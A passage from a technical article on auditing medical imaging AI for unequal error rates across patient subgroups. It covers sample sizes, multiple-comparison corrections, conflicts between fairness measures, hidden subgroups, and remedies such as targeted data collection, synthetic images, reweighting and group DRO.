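An audit for unequal errors runs a finished classifier on test images and counts its mistakes separately for each subgroup. Audits are difficult because auditors must make decisions beforehand and because many subgroups include few sick patients. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, point out that some of these decisions change the results and therefore the conclusions, and argue that auditors should document each decision and the reasons for it. One example is an audit for a hospital that wants a program to move chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung to the top of the radiologists' list.

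### Decisions before the count

The auditors first consider how the program is used and which error is most harmful. In this hospital, a missed patient waits in the ordinary queue, while a false alarm takes a few minutes of a radiologist's time, so the miss rate matters most. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) choose the main measure in the same way for three kinds of hospital prediction. For a sepsis alarm, they use the miss rate at a fixed alarm rate. Fixing the alarm rate prevents a model from looking better simply by flagging more people.

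Next, testers list the subgroups before seeing any results. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* names three kinds that makers use: patient characteristics such as age, sex and race; the scanner and how staff took the image; and the type or size of the disease. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a review from September 2026, recommends also setting a minimum performance for each subgroup in advance. A program that fell below a subgroup's minimum would not go into use for that subgroup.

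The auditors then need to know each patient's subgroup, preferably from the patient's own answers. If nobody recorded an attribute, a second model can estimate it. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) predict attributes such as age group, sex and image quality from the image, then correct the predicted probabilities using a small set of patients whose attributes are known. They handle one attribute at a time because combining attributes quickly reduces the number of patients in each group.

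According to *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), a gap calculated from estimated attributes is biased unless the estimated probabilities are perfectly accurate. Random errors in the attribute tend to shrink the measured gap, as with hospital records of race, but other errors can enlarge it. For example, if blurred X-rays cause errors in the disease model and also tend to make the age model label patients "over 80", the disease model's errors will be concentrated in that group.

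The test labels should not come from the same source as the training labels, or the two can share errors, as in the dispute over chest X-rays. For a collapsed lung, radiologists could reread the images without seeing the original report, or the auditors could use CT scans taken the same day. But not every patient gets a CT scan. If doctors order one for younger patients only when the signs are obvious, the test will contain mostly easy cases from that group, and the classifier's miss rate for younger patients will look too low. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, warn that such selection can invalidate a comparison between groups unless the auditors state how they think patients were selected.

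Finally, the auditors use separate data to fix the decision threshold at the value the hospital will use. If they chose it after seeing the test results, they could pick the threshold with the smallest gap. A team led by the radiologist Paul Yi recommends that researchers and software vendors publish their thresholds, according to Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology*.

### Intervals and sample sizes

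If the program misses a share $m$ of the $n$ sick patients in a subgroup, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$m \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

With a miss rate of 20%, this is plus or minus 8 percentage points for 100 sick patients and plus or minus 2.5 for 1,000. Healthy patients don't count towards $n$, so if one patient in ten is sick, a subgroup needs 10,000 patients to reach the narrower interval.

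Comparing two groups takes more patients, because both rates are uncertain. The number of sick patients needed in each group is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{m_A(1-m_A) + m_B(1-m_B)}{(m_B - m_A)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a gap where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of the stated size.

| True miss rates | Sick patients per group | All patients per group, if 10% are sick |
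|---|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 | 10,900 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 | 2,900 |
| 20% and 40% | 80 | 800 |

Adding patients from the larger group improves the test only up to a limit. If group B has 100 sick patients, and group A has an unlimited number and a miss rate of 20%, the test can reliably detect only gaps of about 13 percentage points or more.

### Small intersections and many comparisons

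Suppose the hospital tests its program on 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have a collapsed lung. If half of these 1,000 are women, a tenth of the women are Black and a fifth of the Black women are under 40, the test includes only ten young Black women with a collapsed lung. If the program misses two of them, its miss rate for this group is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 51%. The hospital therefore can't tell from this test whether the program misses few of the cases in this group or about half.

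In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a statistical test detected the same planted gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling a subgroup "unresolved" if the data can't confirm a gap, and collecting more data or merging the subgroup with similar ones. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the smallest disparity detectable in a group of a given size. In a group of only a few people, even an extreme disparity may be inconclusive.

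Testing many groups creates the opposite problem. Two sexes, four racial groups and four age bands make 32 intersections. If the program treated them all equally and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5% level would be

$$1 - 0.95^{32} = 81\%$$

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.16% for each group. Telling a 20% miss rate from a 25% one then takes about 2,230 sick patients per group instead of 1,090. For the smallest groups, no result could meet the threshold. If the usual miss rate is 20% and a group has three sick patients, the program will miss all three by chance 0.8% of the time, which is still above 0.16%.

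A less strict method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that are flagged wrongly. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) does this for every intersection of the chosen attributes. Its best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Applied to 6,781 defendants, the method showed that the high false-positive rate for African-American defendants came mainly from the younger ones. An audit of race alone would have missed this, but finding it required far more people than most image datasets have in such a group.

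### Looking for causes

A gap that passes these tests is probably real, but its cause is still unknown. One way to look for the cause is to weight the test patients so that the groups match in some other respect. Suppose the hospital's program misses 10% of large lung collapses and 40% of small ones, and large collapses make up 80% of cases in group A and 50% in group B.

$$m_A = 0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 16\%$$

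$$m_B = 0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 40\% = 25\%$$

Weighting B's patients to match A's mix of collapse sizes lowers B's miss rate to 16%, so size explains the whole gap. The program still misses a larger share of the sick people in B, but the hospital now knows that it needs a program that finds small collapses rather than one trained on more images of B.

Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to determine which measures should match across groups under different conditions. If the groups differ only in prevalence and the model does not use group membership, each error rate should be the same across groups. A gap therefore indicates another cause, such as a difference in how the disease looks or a model that infers the group from the image. In most other situations they examine, even the best possible model has unequal error rates, so they consider equal performance an unreliable measure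 of fairness when the data reflect real differences in health.

Tools that automatically diagnose the causes of unequal errors can fail without warning. Roy and colleagues built one that looks for features that stand in for group membership, and tested it on artificial patient data in which they had planted the cause. It found the correct cause in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong list of features to examine, it identified none of 48 cases in which the model was the cause, and its output gave no sign of a problem. They add that a clean audit can mean that there is no gap, that the auditors looked at the wrong features, or that the subgroup was too small.

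### Why fairness measures conflict

An auditor might hope for a program with equal miss rates, equal false-positive rates and equally reliable alarms. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this is generally impossible when prevalence differs. The reliability of an alarm is its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who are really sick. Among $N$ patients with prevalence $p$, the program flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ sick ones and $(1-p)N \times \text{FPR}$ healthy ones, where FNR is the miss rate and FPR the false-positive rate. The ratio of healthy to sick patients among those flagged is also $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. Putting these together gives

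$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same miss rate but different prevalence, the first factor makes their false-positive rates differ, unless every alarm is correct. The table shows two groups of 1,000 patients, with 100 sick people in A and 200 in B.

| What is equal | Group | Sick, flagged | Healthy, flagged | Miss rate | False-positive rate | PPV |
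|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate and PPV | A | 80 | 80 | 20% | 8.9% | 50% |
| | B | 160 | 160 | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Both error rates | A | 80 | 90 | 20% | 10% | 47% |
| | B | 160 | 80 | 20% | 10% | 67% |

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found a much higher false-positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants, and the maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal reliability required unequal error rates.

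Because nearly everyone screened is healthy, a small difference in false-positive rates can mean many extra recalls for one group, so an audit needs that rate as well as the miss rate. A woman can use PPV to judge how worried to be about a recall, but it is a poor test of the program because it will differ between groups with different cancer rates even if the program recognises cancer equally well in both. For triage, the miss rate at a fixed alarm rate fits best, because delay causes the harm and staff can handle only so many alarms.

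For pedestrian detection, auditors can compare subgroups' miss rates at a fixed number of false positives per image. Chouldechova's conflict doesn't arise there, because a false detection contains no pedestrian and so can't be assigned to a subgroup.

The false-positive rate also depends on who is tested. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that the rate can fall just because more healthy people are tested. If a screening program flags 80 of 800 healthy women, the rate is 10%. If the clinic then invites another 800 healthy women at very low risk, and the program flags none of them, the rate drops to 5%, although the same 80 women still get false alarms.

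### Groups that nobody recorded

These tests work only if the auditors know which groups to compare. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined groups hidden inside a single disease label. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different, and a model can do badly on one kind with little effect on its overall result. They tried three ways of finding such groups.

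One way to test for unequal errors is to have a radiologist divide a label into subtypes and mark them on the test images. In one such test, a model found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures overall, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. It missed about four subtle fractures, and with so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 4% to 24%. This method can reveal unequal errors only for subtypes that the radiologist thinks of.

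For the second, a radiologist looked for a pattern in the mistakes of a model trained on the NIH collection and found that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain. The model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall AUC still looked good at 0.87. Patients without a drain have usually not been treated yet, and they are the ones a triage program is supposed to find.

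The third method automatically sorted the images of each disease into clusters by the model's internal features, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. For collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, which matched the pattern the radiologist had found. The method failed on X-rays of arms and hands. The model handled metal implants much better than other abnormalities, but they were about equally common in both clusters (29% and 26%).

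### Automatic subgroup discovery

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied a more elaborate version to 223,228 chest X-rays from an extended release of CheXpert. They first trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart. A second network, CLIP, trained on ordinary photographs and captions, turned each X-ray into a list of numbers describing its appearance. A clustering program then sorted the X-rays into 15 groups using these numbers and the heart model's score. The table compares these groups with 17 groups defined by recorded attributes, such as sex, race, body weight and the direction of the X-ray beam.

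| | Discovered groups | Recorded attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61–92% | 80–94% |
| Sensitivity | 10–98% | 39–60% |
| Groups with a significant difference in accuracy | 11 of 15 | 8 of 17 |
| Groups with a significant difference in sensitivity | 7 of 15 | 6 of 17 |

The discovered groups have much larger gaps, but part of the range from 10% to 98% is produced by the method. The clustering uses the model's own scores, so it can put the patients the model flagged into one group. In a group of only flagged patients, sensitivity is 100% and specificity is zero, however fair the model is. The group with the lowest accuracy comes close to this, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%, and its main characteristic was high scores from the model.

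A more informative group consisted largely of men with a high body-mass index. The model found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts in this group, give or take 10 percentage points. It was weak overall, with a sensitivity of 47% across all patients at a threshold of 0.5, but it did far worse here. Another group with low accuracy contained many patients with pacemakers, which the dataset did not record. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that a hospital could send patients from such groups to a specialist instead of relying on the model.

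Race had one of the largest gaps among the recorded attributes. The model detected 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients and 43% in white patients, but it raised more false alarms in Black patients. The AUC was almost the same for both groups (0.86 and 0.85). A single threshold can produce this pattern when a model gives one group higher scores.

The groups also depend on the network used to find them. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a network trained on biomedical images and text, four of the 15 groups were associated with lung diseases, whereas none of CLIP's had been. The new set included a group of older patients for whom the classifier's sensitivity was 17%. Some groups matched no recorded attribute, so a doctor would have to look through the images to guess what their members have in common.

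In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted the skin images in HAM10000 into seven clusters by appearance. The AUC ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 across the six clusters that contained any malignant lesions, and the clusters corresponded only weakly to age and sex. Low values are partly to be expected, because images that a network represents similarly tend to get similar scores, which makes it harder to rank the patients within a cluster.

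In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) tested whether such methods find failures whose cause is known. They trained chest X-ray models with a planted weakness, such as very few side views of enlarged hearts, and then searched for groups with many errors. The score below is the share of the ten most typical images in a discovered group that had the planted attribute. The baseline is the same share among all misclassified images.

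| Planted weakness | Baseline | Image only | Best combination of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices correlated with the label | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Too few side views | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Wrong labels in frontal views | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The search worked well for the rare side views, especially when it could use the scanner's records, which state the view. It added little when the weakness came from wrong labels, where only three of seven combinations of inputs beat the baseline. An auditor should expect worse results than these, because the researchers reported the best of up to five discovered groups in each run, and an auditor who doesn't already know the weakness can't tell which group is best.

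These searches may miss some weaknesses. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches networks to ignore variations irrelevant to their task. A subtle effect of the scanner may therefore be absent from the features used for clustering, even if it causes errors. Bissoto and colleagues did find that the view and the direction of the beam shaped many of their groups, but those differences are easy to see.

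### Finding the worst group by chance

When a test compares many small subgroups, their measured error rates can differ widely by chance. Suppose a classifier's true miss rate is 20% in each of 32 groups, and the test includes 50 sick patients from each group. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, and the highest and lowest will typically differ by about 23 points. Reporting only this difference would make chance variation look like a serious bias.

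Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in all the summary measures of disparity that they examined, several of which are built into widely used software. The exaggeration is worst when there are many small groups. For the variance between $K$ groups, they could state its size exactly:

$$E[\text{measured variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

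where $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group $k$'s rate. An auditor can estimate the last term and subtract it. Resampling the data to obtain a confidence interval adds noise of its own, so they subtract a second term for that. In a well-known collection of income data, the usual measures showed a statistically significant disparity between groups, but after the correction it was no longer significant.

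For discovered groups, the best protection is to find the groups in one set of patients and measure their errors in another. In the example with 32 groups, the worst group's miss rate would be about 32% in the first set but fall back to around 20% in the second. Bissoto and colleagues formed their groups on 22,263 X-rays, measured the errors on 22,281 others, and applied a Bonferroni correction, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences that remained significant.

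They also added two marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, to a copy of the data, and made both more common on X-rays of sick patients. Without being told about the marks, the method separated all four combinations of them and recovered the gaps between those groups. The marks were deliberately strong, so this is more a minimum requirement than a realistic test. A second set of patients also doesn't help with groups defined by the model's own scores, because a group of patients the model flagged will have few missed cases in any data.

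### How completely studies report subgroup results

The systematic review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, October 2026) checked 87 publications from 2019 to 2026 for ten pieces of information that readers need to judge a subgroup comparison. On average, the publications contained 4.6 of the ten, and none contained them all.

| Information | Share of publications |
|---|---|
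| Number of people in every subgroup | 83% |
| All images of a patient kept in the same set | 47% |
| Intervals or other measures of uncertainty | 44% |
| Decision threshold and how it was chosen | 36% |
| Source of the attribute labels | 30% |
| Results for intersections | 22% |
| Plan for monitoring the gaps after deployment | 8% |

In more than half of the publications, readers cannot tell whether a gap between groups is real or just noise. Of the 46 publications from which Alluhaibi extracted figures, only 12 reported group sizes, uncertainty and, for measures that depend on one, the threshold.

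Some of the 87 were reviews or methods papers, which lowers the percentages because not every item applies to them. But Alluhaibi left out 92 papers that had no results by subgroup, so reporting across diagnostic AI is probably less complete than the table suggests. Reporting looks no better in emergency medicine, where *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found only one study that reported subgroup performance in the recommended way and none that had set a minimum in advance.

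Even complete reports can be hard to combine. Alluhaibi looked closely at five imaging studies that seemed similar enough to average, but did not average them because they measured different things. One measured the false-positive rate of "no finding", another gaps in sensitivity, a third the difference in miss rates between racial groups, and the remaining two used still other measures.

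## Correcting the training data

Developers can change a training set by collecting more images of a group, correcting the labels or generating artificial images. Each remedy addresses only some causes of unequal errors, so a developer who hasn't found the cause can easily choose the wrong one.

### Collecting more images

New images help when the training data contains few examples of a group or when disease looks different in that group, as in the earlier fine-tuning on diverse skin images. They do not help when the images lack the necessary detail.

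*The EMory BrEast imaging Dataset (EMBED)* (Jeong, Vey and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset meant to improve breast cancer programs for Black women. It covers about 116,000 women who had mammograms at four Atlanta hospitals between 2013 and 2020. About 45% of the institution's patients are African American, so the team could assemble a racially mixed dataset from existing records.

| Recorded race | Share | Women |
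|---|---|---|
| African American | 41.6% | 48,246 |
| White | 38.9% | 45,114 |
| Not known | 11.3% | 13,050 |
| Asian | 6.5% | 7,552 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 1.0% | 1,130 |
| More than one | 0.4% | 510 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.3% | 308 |

The collection includes 3,733 women with cancer (3.2%). If cancer were equally common in every racial group, about 240 of them would be Asian and about ten would be American Indian or Alaska Native. The public release contains only about a fifth of the images, according to *The Impact of Longitudinal Mammogram Alignment on Breast Cancer Risk Assessment* (2025). The release is still more useful for comparing groups than the 54,706 mammograms from a 2022 radiology competition, which have no data on race or ethnicity, according to *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025).

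EMBED takes its cancer diagnoses from pathology results, which are more reliable than labels extracted from radiology reports. But pathologists examine tissue only after someone has found something suspicious. If radiologists missed more cancers in one group, some of the women with missed cancers would count as healthy in EMBED until a later examination found the disease.

New images can also introduce a shortcut if most of those added for one group come from a single hospital. File conversion can cause problems too. Some of the Emory mammograms looked washed out after conversion because two scanner manufacturers map brightness differently, so the team had to use a separate conversion for each.

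### Correcting the labels

More images with the same biased labels make a model more certain of the wrong answer. Let $p$ be the true share of sick patients among those with a certain pattern on their X-rays, and $q$ the share of these sick patients whom the labels record as healthy. The share that a model can learn from $n$ such patients is about

$$(1-q)\,p \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{(1-q)p\,\big(1-(1-q)p\big)}{n}}$$

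and $n$ appears only in the second term. If 80% of the patients are sick and the labels miss a quarter of them, the model learns 60%, give or take 10 percentage points with 100 patients and 1 point with 10,000. No number of patients brings it closer to 80%.

Relabelling reduces $q$. Radiologists can reread the images using a consistent rule, or developers can use evidence that the first reader didn't have, such as a biopsy or a later CT scan. Such evidence is better, because new readers may overlook the same faint signs as the old ones. Relabelling adds no patients, so it does little to help a group with few patients. It also doesn't change real differences in prevalence, so a single threshold can still cause unequal errors.

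### AEquity

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a method called AEquity for choosing between more data and different labels before most of the data collection has taken place. On chest X-rays it works like this:

1. The researchers draw a small sample, here 512 X-rays of Black patients and 512 of white patients, about 3% of the available data.
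2. A pretrained network with fixed weights turns each X-ray into a list of numbers.
3. For each diagnosis and group, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. They repeat this with different numbers of X-rays and record the reconstruction error each time.
4. They fit a curve to the errors and use its second derivative, a measure of how sharply it bends, to calculate a value called AEq. It is the base-2 logarithm of an estimated sample size, so a group whose value is higher by 1 needs about twice as many images.
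5. They calculate the same value for the two groups combined.

If the two groups' combined AEq is no higher than their separate values, the groups probably share the same patterns, and collecting equal numbers of images from both should be enough. If combining the groups raises AEq, the method is to collect mainly from the group with the higher AEq, whose images are more varied.

The researchers compare several candidate labels and choose the one for which the two groups' AEq values are closest. They demonstrated this on insurance records, not images. Earlier research found that healthcare costs understate how sick Black patients are. Among high-risk patients, the AEq values for Black and white patients differed by 0.47 when the label was total cost, but did not differ significantly when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

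AEquity can pick the better of two labels, but it can't prove that a label is wrong. A difference in AEq between groups may also mean that the disease is more varied in one of them, and the autoencoder has no independent diagnosis to compare the label with.

The widely quoted figures of 29% to 96.5% are reductions in the difference in AUC between Black and white patients for nine chest X-ray findings. Gulamali and colleagues compared AEquity-guided collection with naive collection, which keeps the racial mix of the original data. The table shows five of the nine findings.

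| Finding | Naive, white | Naive, Black | AEquity, white | AEquity, Black | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 96.5% |
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 90.6% |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 59.5% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 49.4% |
| Consolidation | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 29.0% |

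The largest reduction is for an enlarged heart, where the gap was already very small. For atelectasis, the AUC rose by 0.05 for Black patients and did not fall for white patients, which is a real improvement. For pneumonia, the gap narrowed because the model got worse for white patients, the better-served group, an effect known as levelling down. For consolidation, the model got worse for both groups.

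These results come from a fairly weak network. With a vision transformer, which was more accurate, AEquity recommended keeping the original mix for four of the nine findings. The two largest gaps narrowed only slightly, from 0.074 to 0.070 for pneumothorax and from 0.053 to 0.051 for consolidation. The only clear success was pneumonia, where the AUC for Black patients rose from 0.771 to 0.784 without a loss for white patients.

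In another test on health survey data, the published AEq values were 7.0 for white people and 6.6 for Black people. Under the method's rule, the researchers should have collected more data from white people, but they collected more from Black people, and the gap shrank. Unless the published values contain a misprint, the test's success can't be credited to the rule.

Gulamali and colleagues did not test AEquity on biased X-ray labels because they had no more reliable labels to compare with. They cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that wrong "no finding" labels were about equally common across race and sex but more common in patients over 80. Relabelling might therefore help the oldest patients more than Black patients, although equally frequent label errors can still distort a comparison between groups when prevalence differs.

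### How a diffusion model generates images

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, the computer takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step $t$ increases, until only noise remains. The network receives the noisy image, the step and a description $c$ of the patient, and predicts the noise. Training reduces the average of

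$$\big\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\rVert^2$$

where $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. To produce a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, using the description at every step.

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, generated chest CT images from descriptions that gave the patient's age, sex and whether the scan showed COVID-19. They left the description out 10% of the time in training, so the network could also predict noise without one. When generating images, they exaggerated the difference that the description made:

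$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + w\,\big[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big]$$

with $w = 7$. A higher $w$ makes an image fit its description better, but the images also tend to become more alike.

### Pathology, chest X-rays and skin

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, tested synthetic images on three kinds of task. In pathology, the groups were hospitals, which stain tissue differently. At a new hospital, a model trained with synthetic images and random colour changes was 48.5% more accurate (in relative terms) than one trained on unaltered slides, but only 3.2% more accurate than one trained with colour changes alone. Colour changes alone therefore gave most of the benefit, with much less computation.

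For chest X-rays, Ktena and colleagues trained a generator on 201,055 CheXpert images and a classifier only on the generator's output, then tested the classifier on NIH images that neither model had been trained on. Compared with a classifier trained on real images, the average AUC for five findings rose by 5.2%, and the gap between men and women fell by 44.6%, from about 0.07 to 0.04. Their analysis of the skin models suggests that synthetic images help by making a classifier rely less on features peculiar to one source of data. Balancing the sexes can't explain the improvement, because the generator was given only the diagnosis and not the patient's sex.

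The researchers trained the skin classifier on images of patients in Hawaii and California. In one experiment, they kept at most 100 training images of the less common sex and generated more. Sensitivity to three skin cancers rose by 27.3% on new American patients and by 63.5% on Australian ones, and the gap between the sexes in the Australian images shrank to less than a seventh of its original size. However, they had also trained the generator on unlabelled Australian images, which were not in the original classifier's training data. None of the images from outside the United States had skin-tone labels, so the study can't show whether improvements for dark skin carry over to other countries.

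In *FairGen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted Stable Diffusion, a general image generator. They trained it more often on rare combinations of group and disease, and had physicians choose which of two generated images better matched a diagnosis. The table shows one of their measures, the equal-opportunity gap, which is the difference in how well a classifier detects disease across groups, so lower is better.

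| Training images | Skin, by tone | Brain MRI, by age | Chest X-ray, by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 7.56 | 1.68 | 0.61 |
| With ordinary Stable Diffusion | 8.19 | 1.87 | 0.43 |
| With FairGen | 2.70 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

On chest X-rays, the classifier trained with ordinary Stable Diffusion images had an AUC of 0.76 for women and 0.71 for men. FairGen raised the men's AUC to 0.74, so it did not make the results more equal simply by worsening them for women. The classifier training also gave extra weight to groups with low accuracy, so the images may not account for all of the improvement.

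The study's headline figure of a 95.9% fairness improvement on skin images may be misleading. It matches the average percentage change across four measures, including a performance score that tripled and so counts as an improvement of about 200%. The equal-opportunity gap itself fell by 64%.

### Generators trained on few examples

A generator trained on few images of a group may reproduce the limitations of those images. Fitzpatrick 17k has very few images of cancer on the darkest skin. A generator can produce thousands more by combining what it learned about cancer on light skin with what it learned about dark skin from other diseases. This works if the disease looks similar on light and dark skin. Psoriasis, for example, is often salmon pink on light skin but greyish or violet on dark skin, and a generator trained on few images of psoriasis on dark skin could produce thousands of inaccurate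 ones. Ktena and colleagues also warn that a generator may fail to produce some combinations, or produce only one variety of them.

The FairGen results provide some evidence for this objection, since ordinary Stable Diffusion images widened the gap for skin and brain scans. Ibrahim and colleagues used a separate classifier to check whether their generator's images matched the requested sex and age group. The classifier recognised the requested sex in about 85% of the images but the requested age group in only 33% to 37%, where guessing would give 20%. Age may be hard to see on a CT image, but the generator may also have often produced the wrong age.

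They then trained COVID-19 classifiers and measured their Matthews correlation coefficient in ten groups defined by age and sex. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for random guessing.

| Training images | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Balanced subset of the real images | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 58,499 real mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.85 | 0.33 |
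| 40,000 synthetic, then 585 real | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Training the classifier on a mix of the 40,000 synthetic images and only 500 real ones harmed its performance. Training it on the synthetic images first and the real ones afterwards worked much better, probably because the real images could correct what it had learned from the synthetic ones.

The generator had learned from 62,829 other real images, so the last row does not show that 585 are enough. The researchers also appear to have tested the classifiers on those same 62,829 images, so the gains may be smaller for new patients.

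Tests on outside data are more convincing, and their results are mixed. Ktena and colleagues' X-ray result is the strongest, because the NIH images were not used in training. On three outside collections, FairGen's accuracy remained competitive, but it did not do best on every fairness measure. The outside brain scans had no dementia labels, so that test used age-group prediction instead. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) reports that classifiers trained only on its synthetic chest X-rays did better on real patients than classifiers trained on an earlier generator's images, including in the groups that had done worst. That result compares two generators, so it does not show whether either is as good as collecting more real images.

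### Consent, privacy and categories

Targeted collection requires a record of each patient's group. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* reports that race, ethnicity and insurance status in EMBED come from health records, and that race and ethnicity are self-reported. According to *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, the university's ethics board waived written consent because the data were de-identified. Asking 116,000 women individually would have been very expensive, and those who refused might have differed from those who agreed. However, the waiver meant that the women had no say in this use of their records. Gulamali and colleagues point out that seeking out data from particular groups raises ethical concerns because of a long history of mistrust.

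Removing names protects small groups less than large ones. Someone who knows a woman's age, race and insurance could find her more easily among 308 American Indian or Alaska Native patients than among 45,114 white ones. Jeong and colleagues shifted all dates and at first had the ethics board review each outside request. Many hospitals protect patients by withholding attributes such as race and insurance, which also prevents anyone from checking for unequal errors.

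Demographic categories can be hard to use. The CheXpert race labels in Ktena and colleagues' test include "white" (6,047 people), "white, non-Hispanic" (1,359) and "white, Hispanic" (63) as separate entries. Developers who want equal numbers from each group must first decide which entries to merge. Most collections record sex as male or female only, so developers can't request images of anyone else from a generator that relies on those labels.

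Synthetic images do not remove the privacy problem. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, explain that an attacker can reconstruct individual records from an artificial dataset if it is guaranteed to answer enough questions about the real one accurately. A generator can also memorise training images, and Ktena and colleagues list memorisation of rare attributes and conditions as an unsolved problem. A generator may therefore be most likely to copy images of the patients for whom extra images are most needed.

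## Correcting the training objective and the thresholds

Developers can also leave the images and labels as they are and change how the classifier uses them. They can give some groups more weight in training, concentrate training on the group with the highest loss, remove information about the group from the model's features, or set a separate decision threshold for each group. All four can narrow the error gap between groups, but a smaller gap doesn't always mean the worse-served group is better off.

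### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting multiplies each image's loss by a weight that depends on the patient's group:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{g_i}\,\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big), \qquad w_g = \frac{n}{K\,n_g}$$

where $g_i$ is the group of patient $i$, $n_g$ the number of images from group $g$ and $K$ the number of groups. With 9,000 images from group A and 1,000 from group B, the weights are about 0.56 and 5, and both groups have the same total influence. Resampling achieves this on average by drawing images from each group equally often.

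Both methods need group labels for the training images but not for the patients the finished model will assess. They rely on the group's images being informative and correctly labelled, but too few. Otherwise, extra weight does little, as when Wilson and colleagues tripled the weight of darker-skinned pedestrians and most of the gap remained.

Large networks can also make reweighting less effective by memorising their training images. The loss on every image then approaches zero, so multiplying it by five adds very little. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cite earlier experiments in which reweighting had little effect without regularisation. Regularisation keeps a network from fitting its training images perfectly, for example by stopping the training early or penalising large network weights.

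### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\; L_g(\theta)$$

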